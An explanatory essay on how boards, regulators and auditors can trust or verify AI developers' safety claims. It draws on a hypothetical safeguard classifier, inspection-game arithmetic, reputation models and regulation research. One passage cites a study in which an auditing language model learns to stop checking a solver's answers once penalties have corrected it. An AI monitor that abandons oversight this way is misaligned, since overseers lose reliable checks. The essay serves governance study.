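# Trust and verification in the oversight of safety work at AI developers

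## Who has to trust whom, and what verification means

AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, do most of the safety work on those models themselves. Their engineers test a model for dangerous abilities, build safeguards that limit what it will do, and watch how it behaves once customers and staff start using it. Outsiders see little of this work, and a company's own directors often see little more. Anyone who must judge a model's safety before releasing, buying, insuring or regulating it therefore has to either believe what the people doing the work say or check it.

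Suppose a developer has trained a model that can help a skilled intruder break into computer networks. Shortly before release, an engineer tells the board of directors that the model's safeguard works. The safeguard is a classifier, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks those that ask for help with an attack. In testing, it blocked 98 of every 100 such requests. The directors cannot read the code, and they have perhaps twenty minutes for this agenda item. What can they rely on to judge the engineer's claim?

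The engineer's test figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends on several other things being true. The test requests must resemble those that real intruders will send, and the version tested must be the one now running, with the same settings, for every customer. Nobody can have dropped a batch of tests that went badly, and the two requests that got through must not have been the two most dangerous. A director who accepts the figure accepts all of this as well, probably without noticing. She could ask a second team to write its own requests, or ask someone to compare the version number in the test record with the one in the release system, but then she relies on whoever does the check. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures for the BBC, held that this regress has no complete answer, because every guarantee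 is incomplete and at some point people have to trust. A check on the engineer changes whom the board relies on and for what, and it may still be well worth having.

In AI, the debate about such claims goes back to a workshop in April 2019 and the report that followed a year later. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed that developers had widely adopted ethics principles, but outsiders had little means of telling whether they acted on them. Airline passengers, they wrote, trust an aircraft maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that surround it, not because of its publicity about safety. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be judged using evidence and argument. They proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including third-party auditing, audit trails,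 incident sharing and precise measurement of computing power. They also warned that some important claims cannot be verified, and that the public would still need governments and standards bodies to align developers' incentives with its interest.

### The people a safety claim passes through

Many people relay the 98 percent figure before it reaches anyone who can stop a release. The engineer relies on the operators, who run the training, test and deployment systems, to confirm that the tested version of the classifier is in service and that nobody has switched it off to speed up a slow server. The operators, in turn, trust the engineer's assurance that the classifier will cope with ordinary traffic. A manager who did not run the tests depends on the engineer to report the bad results along with the good, and the engineer depends on the manager not to cut the testing short or hold the bad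 results against her. Managers choose what to report to the board, usually as a summary, so the directors depend on the managers' judgment of what matters as well as on the engineer's calculations.

Developers and people outside the company also have to trust each other. A developer may hire a contractor to build a sealed network for testing a model, and its staff may never check whether the contractor left a connection open. Outside assessors examine a developer's models or safety practices without being its employees, though some now work in its offices. They depend on the developer for access, records and assurance that the model they test is the one on sale, and the developer depends on them to keep its secrets and report fairly. Governments often have to accept a developer's declarations because they lack staff who could test them, while developers rely on governments to protect the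 information they hand over. Rivals also have a stake in one another's honesty. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues asked how a developer could verify that its competitors would follow best practice rather than cut corners.

A false statement can pass through this whole chain without anyone lying. If an operator loosens the classifier's settings and forgets to mention it, the engineer, manager, board and regulator will each repeat the 98 percent figure in good faith.

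### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Philosophers disagree about what trust is, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* records. For the oversight of safety work, it is enough to define trust as reliance on another party's competence, honesty or goodwill in a matter one has not checked. A party is trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. People may trust a charming engineer more than she deserves, and an awkward one less.

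This definition draws on research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. They reduced the many grounds for trust proposed in earlier research to three.

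Ability is skill within a particular domain. The engineer may be excellent at training classifiers but know little about how intruders phrase their requests, so the board has good reason to trust her on the first but not the second. Benevolence is wanting good for the trusting party, apart from any profit in it. An engineer shows it when she tells the board, unasked, that the classifier misses attacks split over several messages, even though nobody would have found out before the release and the news will cost her a bonus. Integrity is holding to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. A team shows some integrity when it sets a pass mark of 95 percent before the test, scores 93 and reports a failure. Consistency alone is not enough because, as Mayer and colleagues point out, a person can be consistently self-serving.

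Each ground can be present without the others, and for safety work the most important gap is between good intentions and competence. Mayer and colleagues use the example of a mentor who wants to help a junior colleague but does not know who in the firm should be told what, and so may seriously harm the colleague's career. An engineer who sincerely wants to stop attacks but has tested the classifier only on requests in English is in the same position. O'Neill treats deception as the real enemy of trust and honest mistakes as a much smaller matter. That is fair as a judgement of character and of what damages a relationship, but an attack that gets past the classifier does the same damage to the network's owner whether or not the engineer was honest.

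A company as a whole can also lack the competence to check its own systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons why a developer's internal tests tend to fall short: the developer cannot fully anticipate the external risks of its own systems, and it has commercial reasons to reach a convenient answer. They note that the British and American government institutes for AI testing examined models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Those cases are evidence for the first reason, because the developers had missed the problems and corrected them once they were shown.

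The three grounds need some care when applied to institutions, because Mayer and his co-authors built their model for one individual trusting another inside an organisation. A company has no personal attachment to a regulator, and since their definition of benevolence excludes the profit motive, a government can count on little benevolence from a firm with shareholders. The government has to rely on the firm's ability and integrity, and it judges integrity largely by whether the firm's past conduct matched its words. Mayer and his co-authors also distinguish trust from cooperation. If the release system refuses to ship a model without a completed safety form, engineers will complete the form, but the board can't infer from this what they would do if the system let them skip it.

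On this view, raising the general level of trust is a poor goal. In *What we don't understand about trust*, a 2013 talk, O'Neill called it a stupid aim, noting that the people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff had too much trust. She argued that people should trust only the trustworthy, judging in each case whether the other party is competent, honest and reliable in the relevant respect. If someone asks whether you trust schoolteachers, she said, the sensible reply is "To do what?" Similarly, a board will learn more by asking whether it trusts its safety team to have rerun the tests after last week's update than by asking whether it trusts the team in general, which yields only a vague impression. Reliability matters here because a competent, honest engineer may still forget to rerun them. O'Neill also suggested that people can give good evidence of their trustworthiness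 by making themselves vulnerable to the other side, as a shop does when it accepts returns without questions. A developer does something similar when it lets an assessor publish findings that the developer cannot edit.

### Whose evidence a check rests on

In their 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Their definition doesn't specify where the evidence must come from, which is a crucial question in oversight. If an engineer hands a colleague a spreadsheet of results and the colleague adds up the columns, the colleague has confirmed only the totals. Verification in the stricter sense means establishing a claim from evidence that does not depend on the word of the party making it. People often call four other activities verification as well.

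| Activity | What happens | Whose evidence it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | A developer judges the risks of its own models and the quality of its own safeguards | The developer's |
| Transparency | A developer makes information public | The developer's, as the developer selected it |
| Model evaluation | Someone measures what a model can do or how it behaves | That of whoever ran the test, inside or outside the company |
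| Audit | An outside assessor examines claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information | Partly the assessor's own observations, partly records and answers from the developer |
| Verification | Someone establishes whether a specific claim is true | Evidence independent of the party making the claim |

The same test can fall under several of these headings. When the engineer runs it, it is a model evaluation that feeds a self-assessment. When an outside assessor writes fresh requests and sends them to the version that customers use, the result can verify or refute the engineer's figure. An audit verifies only as far as the assessor gathers evidence first-hand, so Brundage and his co-authors grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much each audit still relies on the company's word.

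A claim also has to be specific enough to verify. "The safeguard works" is too vague, but someone can verify that a given version blocked 98 of 100 requests in a given set, and that the same version has handled all customer traffic since a given date. Even then, the board may have confirmed the wrong thing, because the classifier may guard the public product while the company's own staff use the model without it. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, in which people examine one component and draw conclusions about the whole organisation.

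### Why publication does not settle the matter

Some of the material should stay secret, which is part of why the developer cannot simply publish everything and let the world judge. The list of requests that got past the classifier, for example, would be the most informative page of the test report and also the most useful to an intruder. Brundage and colleagues note that developers already withhold, for the same reason, details of how they think someone might use a model to build biological or chemical weapons. They add that developers may use some dangerous systems only internally, where the public cannot test them.

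Interpreting what companies do publish takes expertise. A lay reader can learn almost nothing from a figure of 98 percent without knowing who wrote the requests and how hard they tried. The British Academy's *Trust Trustworthiness Transparency* says that openness gives institutions some incentive to meet the expected standards, but that people with less time or knowledge often can't understand or assess the published content. Readers of a public report also usually can't tell whether the company softened or left out its worst findings.

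O'Neill goes further and argues that openness can make matters worse, because people who know that the public will read everything they write may massage the truth or write bland reports. In support, she observes that trust in Britain seemed to decline as transparency increased. This is weak evidence, since in the same lectures she doubts that trust had really declined and thinks the polls recorded what people say rather than whom they rely on. Her argument is plausible even without that trend, because an engineer who expects newspapers to publish her memo has a reason to leave out the paragraph about attacks split over several messages.

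O'Neill proposes instead that institutions account for their work to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. For AI developers, that suggests an assessor who is allowed to see confidential material. Such an assessor could also check whether a developer has a real security reason for not publishing something, since security is sometimes a convenient excuse and only someone who has seen the material can tell.

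### Three meanings of "substitute"

People who ask whether trust can replace verification may mean any of three arrangements, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

In the simplest arrangement, the board trusts the engineer and nobody retests the classifier. Mayer and colleagues describe something close to this in self-directed work teams, where observing employees directly becomes impractical and trust has to replace supervision. Some safety work is similar, because no one can supervise every judgement about which odd results to investigate. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, takes the opposite view. It makes developers responsible for proving that their systems perform as claimed, and quotes advocacy groups who reject reliance on companies' good will. The choice between these views depends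 on how often capable and honest people are wrong about a safeguard, and on how much harm an error does. Without checks, the board also never learns whether its trust was justified unless something goes wrong.

Trust can also reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose an independent team has retested the engineer's last ten safeguards and each time got roughly the figure she reported. The board might then retest only one in four of her new safeguards. Its trust in her comes from the earlier checks, and it can revise that trust as new results come in, much as O'Neill describes people placing a little trust after a few questions and then revising it as they observe performance. The weakness of this approach is that ability is specific to a domain. Ten accurate reports on classifiers that screen single requests are little evidence that her first report on a model that works unattended for days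 will be accurate, and AI developers change what they build more often than most firms do.

In the last arrangement, trust makes checks work rather than replacing them. An auditor with access to the right systems can compare version numbers without anyone's goodwill. But she won't know to ask about settings that somebody loosened on Friday unless the operator mentions it, and the operator has to decide whether mentioning it is safe. Mayer and colleagues observe that an employee may hesitate to confide a mistake even to a highly skilled superior of known integrity, because the superior might use the information for the company's benefit at the employee's expense. This kind of trust matters more when more of the evidence exists only in people's heads and less of it is in logs that nobody can alter. If engineers report more faults to managers they trust, a company has a strong reason to protect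 engineers who speak up, but that isn't a reason to retest the classifier less often.

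## When checking is worth its cost

Deciding how often to retest a safeguard resembles an older problem in arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to monitor each other's compliance with arms-control agreements. Neither could inspect everything constantly, so mathematicians began to work out how a few inspections could catch or deter cheating. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the theory that grew out of this work and its later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources faces an inspectee who is bound by a rule but has something to gain from breaking it.

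Suppose a developer has promised a regulator that it will rerun the tests on its classifier after every update to the model. The tests take two weeks, and a rival is about to release a similar product. The developer could break its promise by skipping the tests and reporting that they went well. The regulator can send an inspector to examine the records and try some requests of their own, or accept the report. The figures below are invented, and sums of money are in millions of dollars.

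| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| b | The developer's gain from a breach that nobody finds | 20 |
| F | The developer's loss if a check finds the breach | 80 |
| c | The cost of one check | 1 |
| L | The harm that the regulator averts by finding a breach | 100 |
| d | Detection probability, the chance that a check finds a breach that is really there | 0.5 |
| q | The chance, as the regulator sees it, that the developer has committed a breach | varies |
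| p | The share of updates that the regulator checks | varies |

A check costs 1 whatever it finds. It averts the loss of 100 only if the developer has skipped the tests and the check brings this to light, so on average it saves q × d × L. Checking therefore pays when

q > c/(dL),

which with these figures is 1/(0.5 × 100), or 2 percent. A regulator that sees one chance in a hundred of a skipped test should accept the report, and one that sees one chance in twenty should send someone.

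In this limited sense, trust does replace a check and saves the effort of making one. But the regulator's belief has to be right, and the level of suspicion that justifies a check falls as the potential harm rises. If a breach could do 10,000 units of harm instead of 100, a check would be worthwhile at any suspicion above 0.02 percent, or one chance in 5,000. It is hard to see how anyone could know an engineer well enough to be sure the risk was below that level.

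The developer has its own sum to do. A check takes place with probability p and finds the breach with probability d, so the developer loses F with probability pd and keeps b the rest of the time. The breach stops paying when pd × F is at least (1 − pd) × b, which rearranges to

p ≥ b/(d(b + F)).

With the invented figures this is 20/(0.5 × 100), so the regulator has to check 40 percent of updates. If the check found only one breach in ten, the required rate would be 200 percent, so no possible rate of checking would deter the developer. Even if the regulator checked every update, a developer that always skipped the tests would gain 20 nine times out of ten and lose 80 once, for an average profit of 10.

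The regulator could solve this by raising the penalty to 180, which would be just enough if it also checked every update. Or it could run several different checks on each update. Three poor checks that fail for unrelated reasons would together find about 27 percent of breaches, and 20 percent is enough. But the reasons must be unrelated, since three people who read the same falsified test record amount to one check.

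### Penalties, and the temptation to stop looking

A larger penalty has a drawback that isn't obvious from the developer's calculation alone. If the regulator never checked, the developer would always skip the tests. The regulator would then want to check every time, the developer would start to comply, and the checks would waste money. The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, with the regulator checking 40 percent of updates and the developer skipping the tests on 2 percent, because neither can then do better by changing its behaviour alone. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the general solution for checks that sometimes miss violations.

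The developer skips tests 2 percent of the time, which is the regulator's threshold for checking, c/(dL). This threshold does not depend on the penalty, F. If the penalty rises from 80 to 180, the regulator needs to check only 20 percent of updates instead of 40, but the developer still skips tests 2 percent of the time. According to Kolokoltsov and colleagues, the political scientist George Tsebelis reached the same conclusion about crime, that at equilibrium heavier sentences change how often the police enforce the law but not the crime rate. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' own version of the game, the inspector keeps the fine, so a heavier fine also makes checks more profitable and breaches rarer. A public regulator that passes fines on to the treasury doesn't have this incentive. Better detection helps in both versions. With the penalty at 80, raising d from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the required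 rate of checks from 40 to 25 percent and the rate of breaches from 2 to 1.25 percent.

The same problem arises when one AI model checks another. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to solve programming problems and a second to audit the answers. They argue that once strong penalties have corrected the solver's behavior, auditing mostly uses up resources and raises false alarms, so the auditor learns to stop. Their solution is a program that keeps changing the rewards as the two models adapt, which cut hallucinated answers by up to 52 percent on programming benchmarks. A regulator can't revise its fines every week, so it needs a more stable system of penalties.

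Game theorists propose that the inspector announce a random schedule and stick to it, which they call inspector leadership. Suppose the regulator commits to checking 45 percent of updates, chosen by lottery. The developer now loses by skipping any test, so it skips none, and the regulator spends 0.45 per update on checks. Without the commitment, checks and undiscovered breaches together cost the regulator an average of 2 per update. But once the developer complies, each check looks pointless. Someone in the budget office will notice that the last thirty checks found nothing and propose cancelling the next one. If the regulator agrees, the developer no longer loses by skipping tests. A statute or contract should therefore fix the rate, so that officials can't lower it even in a year when they have good reason to trust the developer.

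When checks can produce false alarms, a regulator has to check more often to deter dishonesty. If one check in ten wrongly convicts an honest developer, developers gain less from being honest, and the regulator has to check 48 percent of updates instead of 40. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, studied inspections with false alarms and found that an inspector who announces plausible procedures in advance can still expect lawful behaviour under reasonable assumptions.

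A developer can also count visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyses an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods to cover and an inspectee who sees each inspection take place. With one inspection to spread over four quarters, a penalty equal to the gain from a breach, and checks that never miss, the inspector should visit in the first quarter with probability 20 percent. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 25 percent in the second quarter, 33 percent in the third and 100 percent in the fourth. If the inspector commits to a strategy and announces it in advance, the inspectee acts lawfully while an inspection remains, but can commit a breach undetected after the last one. An assessor whose contract allows one visit a year, and who uses it in January, reveals to the developer that nobody will look again until next January. It would be better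 to hold a visit in reserve, or to keep the developer from knowing how many are left.

### What a clean audit is worth

Most audits find nothing seriously wrong, and the regulator has to decide how much a clean report should reassure it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers have skipped their tests, so that before any audit each developer has a 10 percent chance of being in breach. If an audit finds half of the breaches and never accuses an honest developer, 50 of the 100 pass along with all 900 honest ones. Of the 950 clean reports, 50 are wrong, so a developer with a clean report still has a 5.3 percent chance of being in breach. If the audit finds only one breach in ten, 90 of the 990 clean reports are wrong, and the chance is 9.1 percent. The regulator learns almost nothing from this weaker audit, though a public announcement of the result would look the same. Seven independent audits of the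 weaker kind would be needed to lower the chance as far as one of the better kind.

These figures also determine when the regulator should stop checking. With d at 0.5, a check is worthwhile whenever suspicion exceeds 2 percent, so at 5.3 percent the regulator should check again. A second clean result lowers suspicion to 2.7 percent and a third to 1.4 percent, when it can reasonably stop. With d at 0.1, the threshold is 10 percent. The first audit only just breaks even, and after one clean result a second is not worthwhile, although the regulator is nearly as suspicious as it was at the start. It stops because its checks are poor, but an outsider could easily think it stopped because it was confident in the developer.

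Repeating an audit helps only if each audit has a new chance of catching what earlier ones missed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls on personal data and spots a fault in an examined control 80 percent of the time. One audit has a 32 percent chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 68.6 percent chance. The paper concludes that better detection and better targeting help more than extra auditors. The formula alone doesn't show this, since examining twice as many controls would double the chance in a single audit, to 64 percent. The argument depends on cost, because automated checks can raise the detection rate for almost nothing. The 68.6 percent is also too high if the auditor's method can't reveal certain faults, since it will miss them every year. For an AI developer, the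 detection rate depends largely on which systems and records the auditor may see.

### Reputation as a substitute for fines

A developer might behave well without a regulator because it wants customers, investors and governments to keep believing it. A simple model shows when that is enough. Let v be what the developer earns per period from being trusted, and let δ be its discount factor, the value today of one dollar next period. δ is near 1 for a developer that is patient and certain to be in business next year, and lower for one that may soon run out of money or expects a rival to take the market.

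A breach brings in b now. With probability r somebody discovers it, and from the next period on the developer earns nothing from trust. The trust it stands to lose is worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which sums to δv/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

δrv/(1 − δ) ≥ b.

If v is 5, δ is 0.9 and b is 20, future trust is worth 45, so r must be at least 20/45, or about 0.44. In this model, the developer keeps its gain even if the truth comes out, as a company may keep the customers it won by releasing early.

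The condition therefore includes its own detection probability, r. A reputation for honesty restrains a developer only if dishonesty has a fair chance of being discovered, and outsiders see little of a developer's safety work. If r were 0.1 instead of 0.44, trust would have to be worth 22 per period instead of 5 to have the same effect. The argument that market reputation makes checks unnecessary relies on someone else checking for free, perhaps a journalist, a former employee or a customer with a broken network.

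A race makes this worse. The prize for releasing first raises b, and the fear of falling behind lowers δ, because profits that depend on still being in the race in three years count for less.

| Situation | δ | b | Value of future trust | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm market | 0.9 | 20 | 45 | 44% |
| Bigger prize for speed | 0.9 | 30 | 45 | 67% |
| Shorter horizon | 0.8 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
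| Both | 0.8 | 30 | 20 | 150%, so reputation fails |

A modest fall in the discount factor reduces a developer's reliability more here than a 50 percent rise in the prize does. A developer with an excellent record from calmer years may therefore have become less reliable even if its staff and their principles have not changed. Imitation could spread the effect. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also model a large population whose members copy whoever seems to be doing well instead of calculating. In such a population, one developer that skips its tests and prospers in public weakens the restraint on all the others.

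The model may still understate the value of reputation because it counts only money. The criminologist John Braithwaite and his colleague Brent Fisse interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through public scandals. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) reports that few of the companies had suffered financially and few executives worried much about financial losses, but they cared deeply about their own good name and the company's. A developer whose staff feel this way has a higher v than its accounts suggest. The formula still needs r, because these executives had been through a scandal, and a scandal happens only when someone finds something out.

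### Starting with cooperation

So far the inspector has treated every developer alike. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators to cooperate at first and get tougher only with firms that took advantage of this. They called this approach responsive regulation, and meant it to settle a long dispute between people who think companies obey only under threat and people who think persuasion works.

Part of their argument comes from a game theory model by John Scholz, in which a firm wants to keep its costs down and a regulator wants compliance. In a single encounter each does better by exploiting the other, but over many encounters both gain if they cooperate. Scholz found that the regulator does well with tit-for-tat, which means cooperating until the firm cheats, punishing it promptly, and forgiving it as soon as it complies again.

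Ayres and Braithwaite's argument draws partly on Braithwaite's fieldwork in coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies. Many managers there met costly legal requirements even where inspectors prosecuted no one, and they became stubborn when inspectors treated them as crooks. Others cheated whenever it was profitable, and the same manager could comply in one month and cheat in another. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that tit-for-tat suits all of them, because it punishes cheating without insulting conscientious managers. Laboratory experiments in which control lowers people's effort are relevant to the claim that tit-for-tat doesn't insult the conscientious.

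A regulator needs a range of penalties to carry this out. Ayres and Braithwaite arrange them in a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the licence and, at the top, its permanent loss. For the developer that skipped its retest, the regulator might start with a phone call and a new deadline. If the developer misses that deadline, the regulator sends a letter, then imposes a fine, and finally orders the model withdrawn. The intermediate steps matter because a regulator whose only power is to shut a company down can't reasonably use it over a late test report, and the company knows this. They also discourage delay. A firm will usually prolong negotiations if it faces no penalty for doing so, and it has less reason to if each step is worse than the last.

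Cooperation can improve detection too. According to Ayres and Braithwaite, mine inspectors who arrived as friendly persuaders learned more than those who arrived as policemen. Safety directors would take the friendly inspectors aside, point out a hazard that head office had refused to pay to fix, and ask them to insist on a repair. In the inspection game, this good relationship raised d. But Ayres and Braithwaite argue that the safety directors talked partly because the inspectors had the power to punish, and would have had less reason to confide in an agency that never punished anyone.

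The evidence for the scheme is thinner than its influence suggests. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who judged from his experience with American price controls in the Second World War that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey if the threat to the 5 percent was credible. These percentages are one official's impression of wartime shopkeepers and manufacturers, and nobody should apply them to a handful of AI developers. A survey of 96 Australian agencies found a group with enormous powers that they hardly ever used, but it couldn't show whether those agencies achieved more than the rest.

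Responsive regulation also depends on inspections, because a regulator playing tit-for-tat can respond only to the breaches it finds. If it checks 40 percent of updates and each check catches a breach one time in ten when there is one to find, it will learn of 4 breaches in 100 and continue to show goodwill after the other 96. Ayres and Braithwaite accept that persuasion fails with a firm that cares only about profit and meets the regulator once. They also warn that the long relationships that build cooperation make it easier for a firm to capture its regulator, and they want public interest groups to take part as a third party.

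Braithwaite (2005) argues in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* that regulators should normally try talking first, even when the operator of a nuclear power station flouts safety rules, though they may skip that step for compelling reasons. For a model that could do irreversible harm in its first week on sale, settling concerns before release matters more than the regulator's tone, and the regulator can stay friendly with the developer while the release waits.

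### Mistakes, guesses and disasters

Penalties work on people who are deciding whether to break a rule. The operator who loosened the classifier's settings on Friday and forgot about it made no such decision and gained nothing, and a fine ten times as large wouldn't have helped him remember. Braithwaite thinks that when both persuasion and punishment fail with a company, the most common reason is that its managers don't know how to comply. He would replace them, or take away the company's licence if the whole management is inadequate. The deterrence formula doesn't apply to such cases, but the regulator's threshold, q > c/(dL), still does, because an accidental gap in a safeguard is as worth finding as a deliberate one. Random visits work against cheats because they can't predict them, but inspectors looking for mistakes should visit when mistakes are likely, such as in the week after a rushed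 update.

*Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory, grants that in practice inspectees behave lawfully in the vast majority of cases. This could be because deterrence works or equally because most of them would have complied anyway, and a regulator can't determine which from the models alone. It would therefore be wrong to assume that most inspectees comply only because they have calculated that cheating isn't worth the risk.

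Nobody knows the real numbers. If the harm from a skipped test might be anywhere between 10 and 1,000, the threshold for checking lies anywhere between 20 percent and 0.2 percent, and two sensible officials could reach opposite decisions. The chance of a breach is hard to estimate from past cases because undetected breaches are missing from the record. Theorists often avoid the difficulty by assuming the information is available. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models audits of whether a company has removed people's data from a trained model, and assumes the auditor has complete information about the model's relevant characteristics, on the ground that official registries and investigative powers could supply it. Detection probability is the easiest of these numbers to measure. A developer can plant twenty known faults in a test system and count how many the assessor finds, although planted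 faults may be easier to find than those nobody anticipated.

The most serious difficulty is losses that occur before anyone can react. Reputation and tit-for-tat both need a next round in which the wronged party can withdraw its trust or raise the penalty. A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so beyond some point F stops growing while L doesn't. A check prevents a loss only if it comes first, so where a single breach could do 10,000 of harm, the regulator has to check before every release, and the quality of the check then matters most. At a suspicion of 2 percent, the expected harm before any check is 200. A check that finds half of all breaches reduces it to 100, and one that finds nine in ten reduces it to 20, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 80 more for the better check.

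## How trust affects what engineers report

The person who could tell a checker where to look is often the one who made the mistake, and she may have good reasons to keep quiet.

Suppose an engineer is reading server logs for an unrelated task nine days before a release. She notices that when traffic is heavy, the classifier sometimes takes too long to respond, and the system then lets the request through unchecked. The tests that produced the 98 percent figure ran under light traffic, so nobody has seen this before.

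An engineer who finds that requests skip a safeguard under load, because of a time limit she chose, first has to decide whether to report it. Doing so means admitting a mistake. She may also doubt that the problem is real, because the logs are messy and another team looks after the servers. If she tells her manager, he has to believe her, and he has already promised his own boss a release date. He might ask for another week of data, which sounds responsible but would delay the news until just before the release. If he passes it on, somebody has to summarize it for a weekly report, where "requests skip the safeguard under load" easily becomes "latency issue, fix under way". An executive then has to hold up the release over something that may affect one request in a thousand. If each of these four people has an 80 percent chance of doing their part, the engineer's discovery will stop the release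 only 41 percent of the time.

Fear of blame mostly stops bad news at the start of this chain, and doubt mostly stops it later. *Regulating Aged Care* (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite, 2007), a study of nursing-home inspection in three countries, describes a case from Texas. An assistant director of nursing recognised a nurse's aide in a training class and warned the home about his abusive behaviour at an earlier job. The home ignored the warning, and in 1993 the aide raped a resident. Two other aides told their supervisor what they suspected, but she did nothing and left for lunch. They then told the charge nurse, who decided that the physical evidence was an infection. More courage from these three members of staff would have changed nothing, because they all spoke up and their superiors did not believe them, or did not want to.

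Fear can also suppress bad news at the last stage, after inspectors have found the problem. In another American nursing home, inspectors accompanied by researchers found rodent droppings and a month of missing medication records, and thought the home should probably close. But a nursing-home lawyer had recently given them a gruelling time over a different case, and they treated the home leniently to avoid going through that again.

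### Better teams, more reported errors

The best-known evidence that trust helps people report their mistakes comes from a study of medication errors in hospitals. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, among eight nursing units, those whose nurses rated their manager and their unit more highly had higher rates of detected errors. The result surprised Amy Edmondson, who had joined a Harvard team counting these errors in the early 1990s and expected units with good leadership and good relationships to make fewer of them.

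Edmondson reasoned that a detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Suppose one unit makes 20 errors a month and reports half, while another makes 30 and reports one in five. The first unit will report 10 errors and the second 6, so a hospital director who looks only at the totals will wrongly conclude that the second unit makes fewer errors. Edmondson thought that willingness to report might be the stronger influence where errors have serious consequences. The Harvard team's investigators read patients' records but also asked staff about errors, so their count depended partly on what nurses chose to tell them.

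Harvard Magazine reported that managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. One nurse in a punitive unit who had made a mistake said she "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Edmondson called the atmosphere in the open units psychological safety, which roughly means that people expect they can admit a mistake or ask a question without being humiliated or punished. She stressed that it belongs to small groups, typically of four to 20 people, and not to a whole organisation. An AI developer could therefore score well on a company-wide survey while the eight people who maintain its classifier are afraid of their manager.

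Eight units are a small sample, and the better-rated ones may really have made more errors, perhaps because their patients needed more drugs. Edmondson's explanation fits what she learned about the managers, but the correlation alone can't prove it. The correlation still makes a low count of reported errors ambiguous. If a developer's safety team reports no faults for three months, the board needs other evidence to tell whether the work was good or faults went unreported.

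Even willing staff report only part of what goes wrong. *Use of Chart and Record Reviews to Detect Medication Errors*, a study at an American state psychiatric hospital, cites a comparison at Brigham and Women's Hospital in which independent reviewers found about 1,000 errors for every one that staff reported. The ratio doesn't show how many of those errors mattered. But if it is close to typical, a manager who doubled the number of reports would still hear of only about two errors in a thousand, so the hospital would need someone to read the records as well.

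Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, define an error as an unnecessary or incorrect task that people could have avoided by sharing information they already had. In one example, staff prepared a patient for a colonoscopy before the specialist had reviewed her case and found that she didn't need one. Similarly, an operator who loosens a classifier's settings could save a developer's engineers two weeks of useless testing by telling them about the change.

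### Inspectors and the managers they trust

Trust between organisations is harder to study, but the Australian government created a good opportunity in 1987 when it took over nursing home inspections. Teams of at least two inspectors spent an average of six and a half hours in each home, rated it on 31 standards, and discussed the ratings with the staff. In *Trust and Compliance*, Braithwaite and Makkai (1994) used inspections of 410 homes and interviews with their directors to test whether managers abused the inspectors' trust. Compliance improved more after an inspection when managers believed the inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. The inspectors did not trust everyone equally, and they intervened more in homes that seemed likely to slip into poor care.

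This supports the advice to start with cooperation, though a later analysis of the same programme is less encouraging. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, examined 341 of the homes that inspectors visited again, mostly 18 to 20 months later. They controlled for each home's first score and tested whether homes improved more when their managers felt fairly treated. Of the aspects of fairness they measured, only the manager's sense of having had some control over the process was associated with improvement. Homes whose managers thought the inspectors were unbiased, consistent or respectful of their rights did not improve significantly more than the rest.

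The timing of the survey weakens even that result. The researchers asked managers about fairness after the second inspection, and one question was whether what they had told the inspectors two years earlier had influenced their ratings. Managers who had just received a good report may have remembered the inspectors as better listeners than they were.

Kindness alone seems to do little. *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards* (1994) reports that compliance fell in nursing homes whose inspectors took a stigmatising attitude to failures. Results were best where inspectors practised reintegrative shaming, making their disapproval plain while still treating the offender as a member of the community. Homes with tolerant and understanding inspectors came in between. Shaming had no effect where the home and the inspectors had no existing relationship, so an assessor who first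 meets a developer's staff a week before release can't count on this approach.

Braithwaite and his co-authors report that nursing homes that were open with inspectors improved more, even after allowing for other influences, and that inspectors treated concealment as a warning sign. A 2016–2018 project at Erasmus University Rotterdam concluded that healthcare providers give more information to a regulator they trust, and that this trust depends on the regulator's fairness, expertise and responsiveness.

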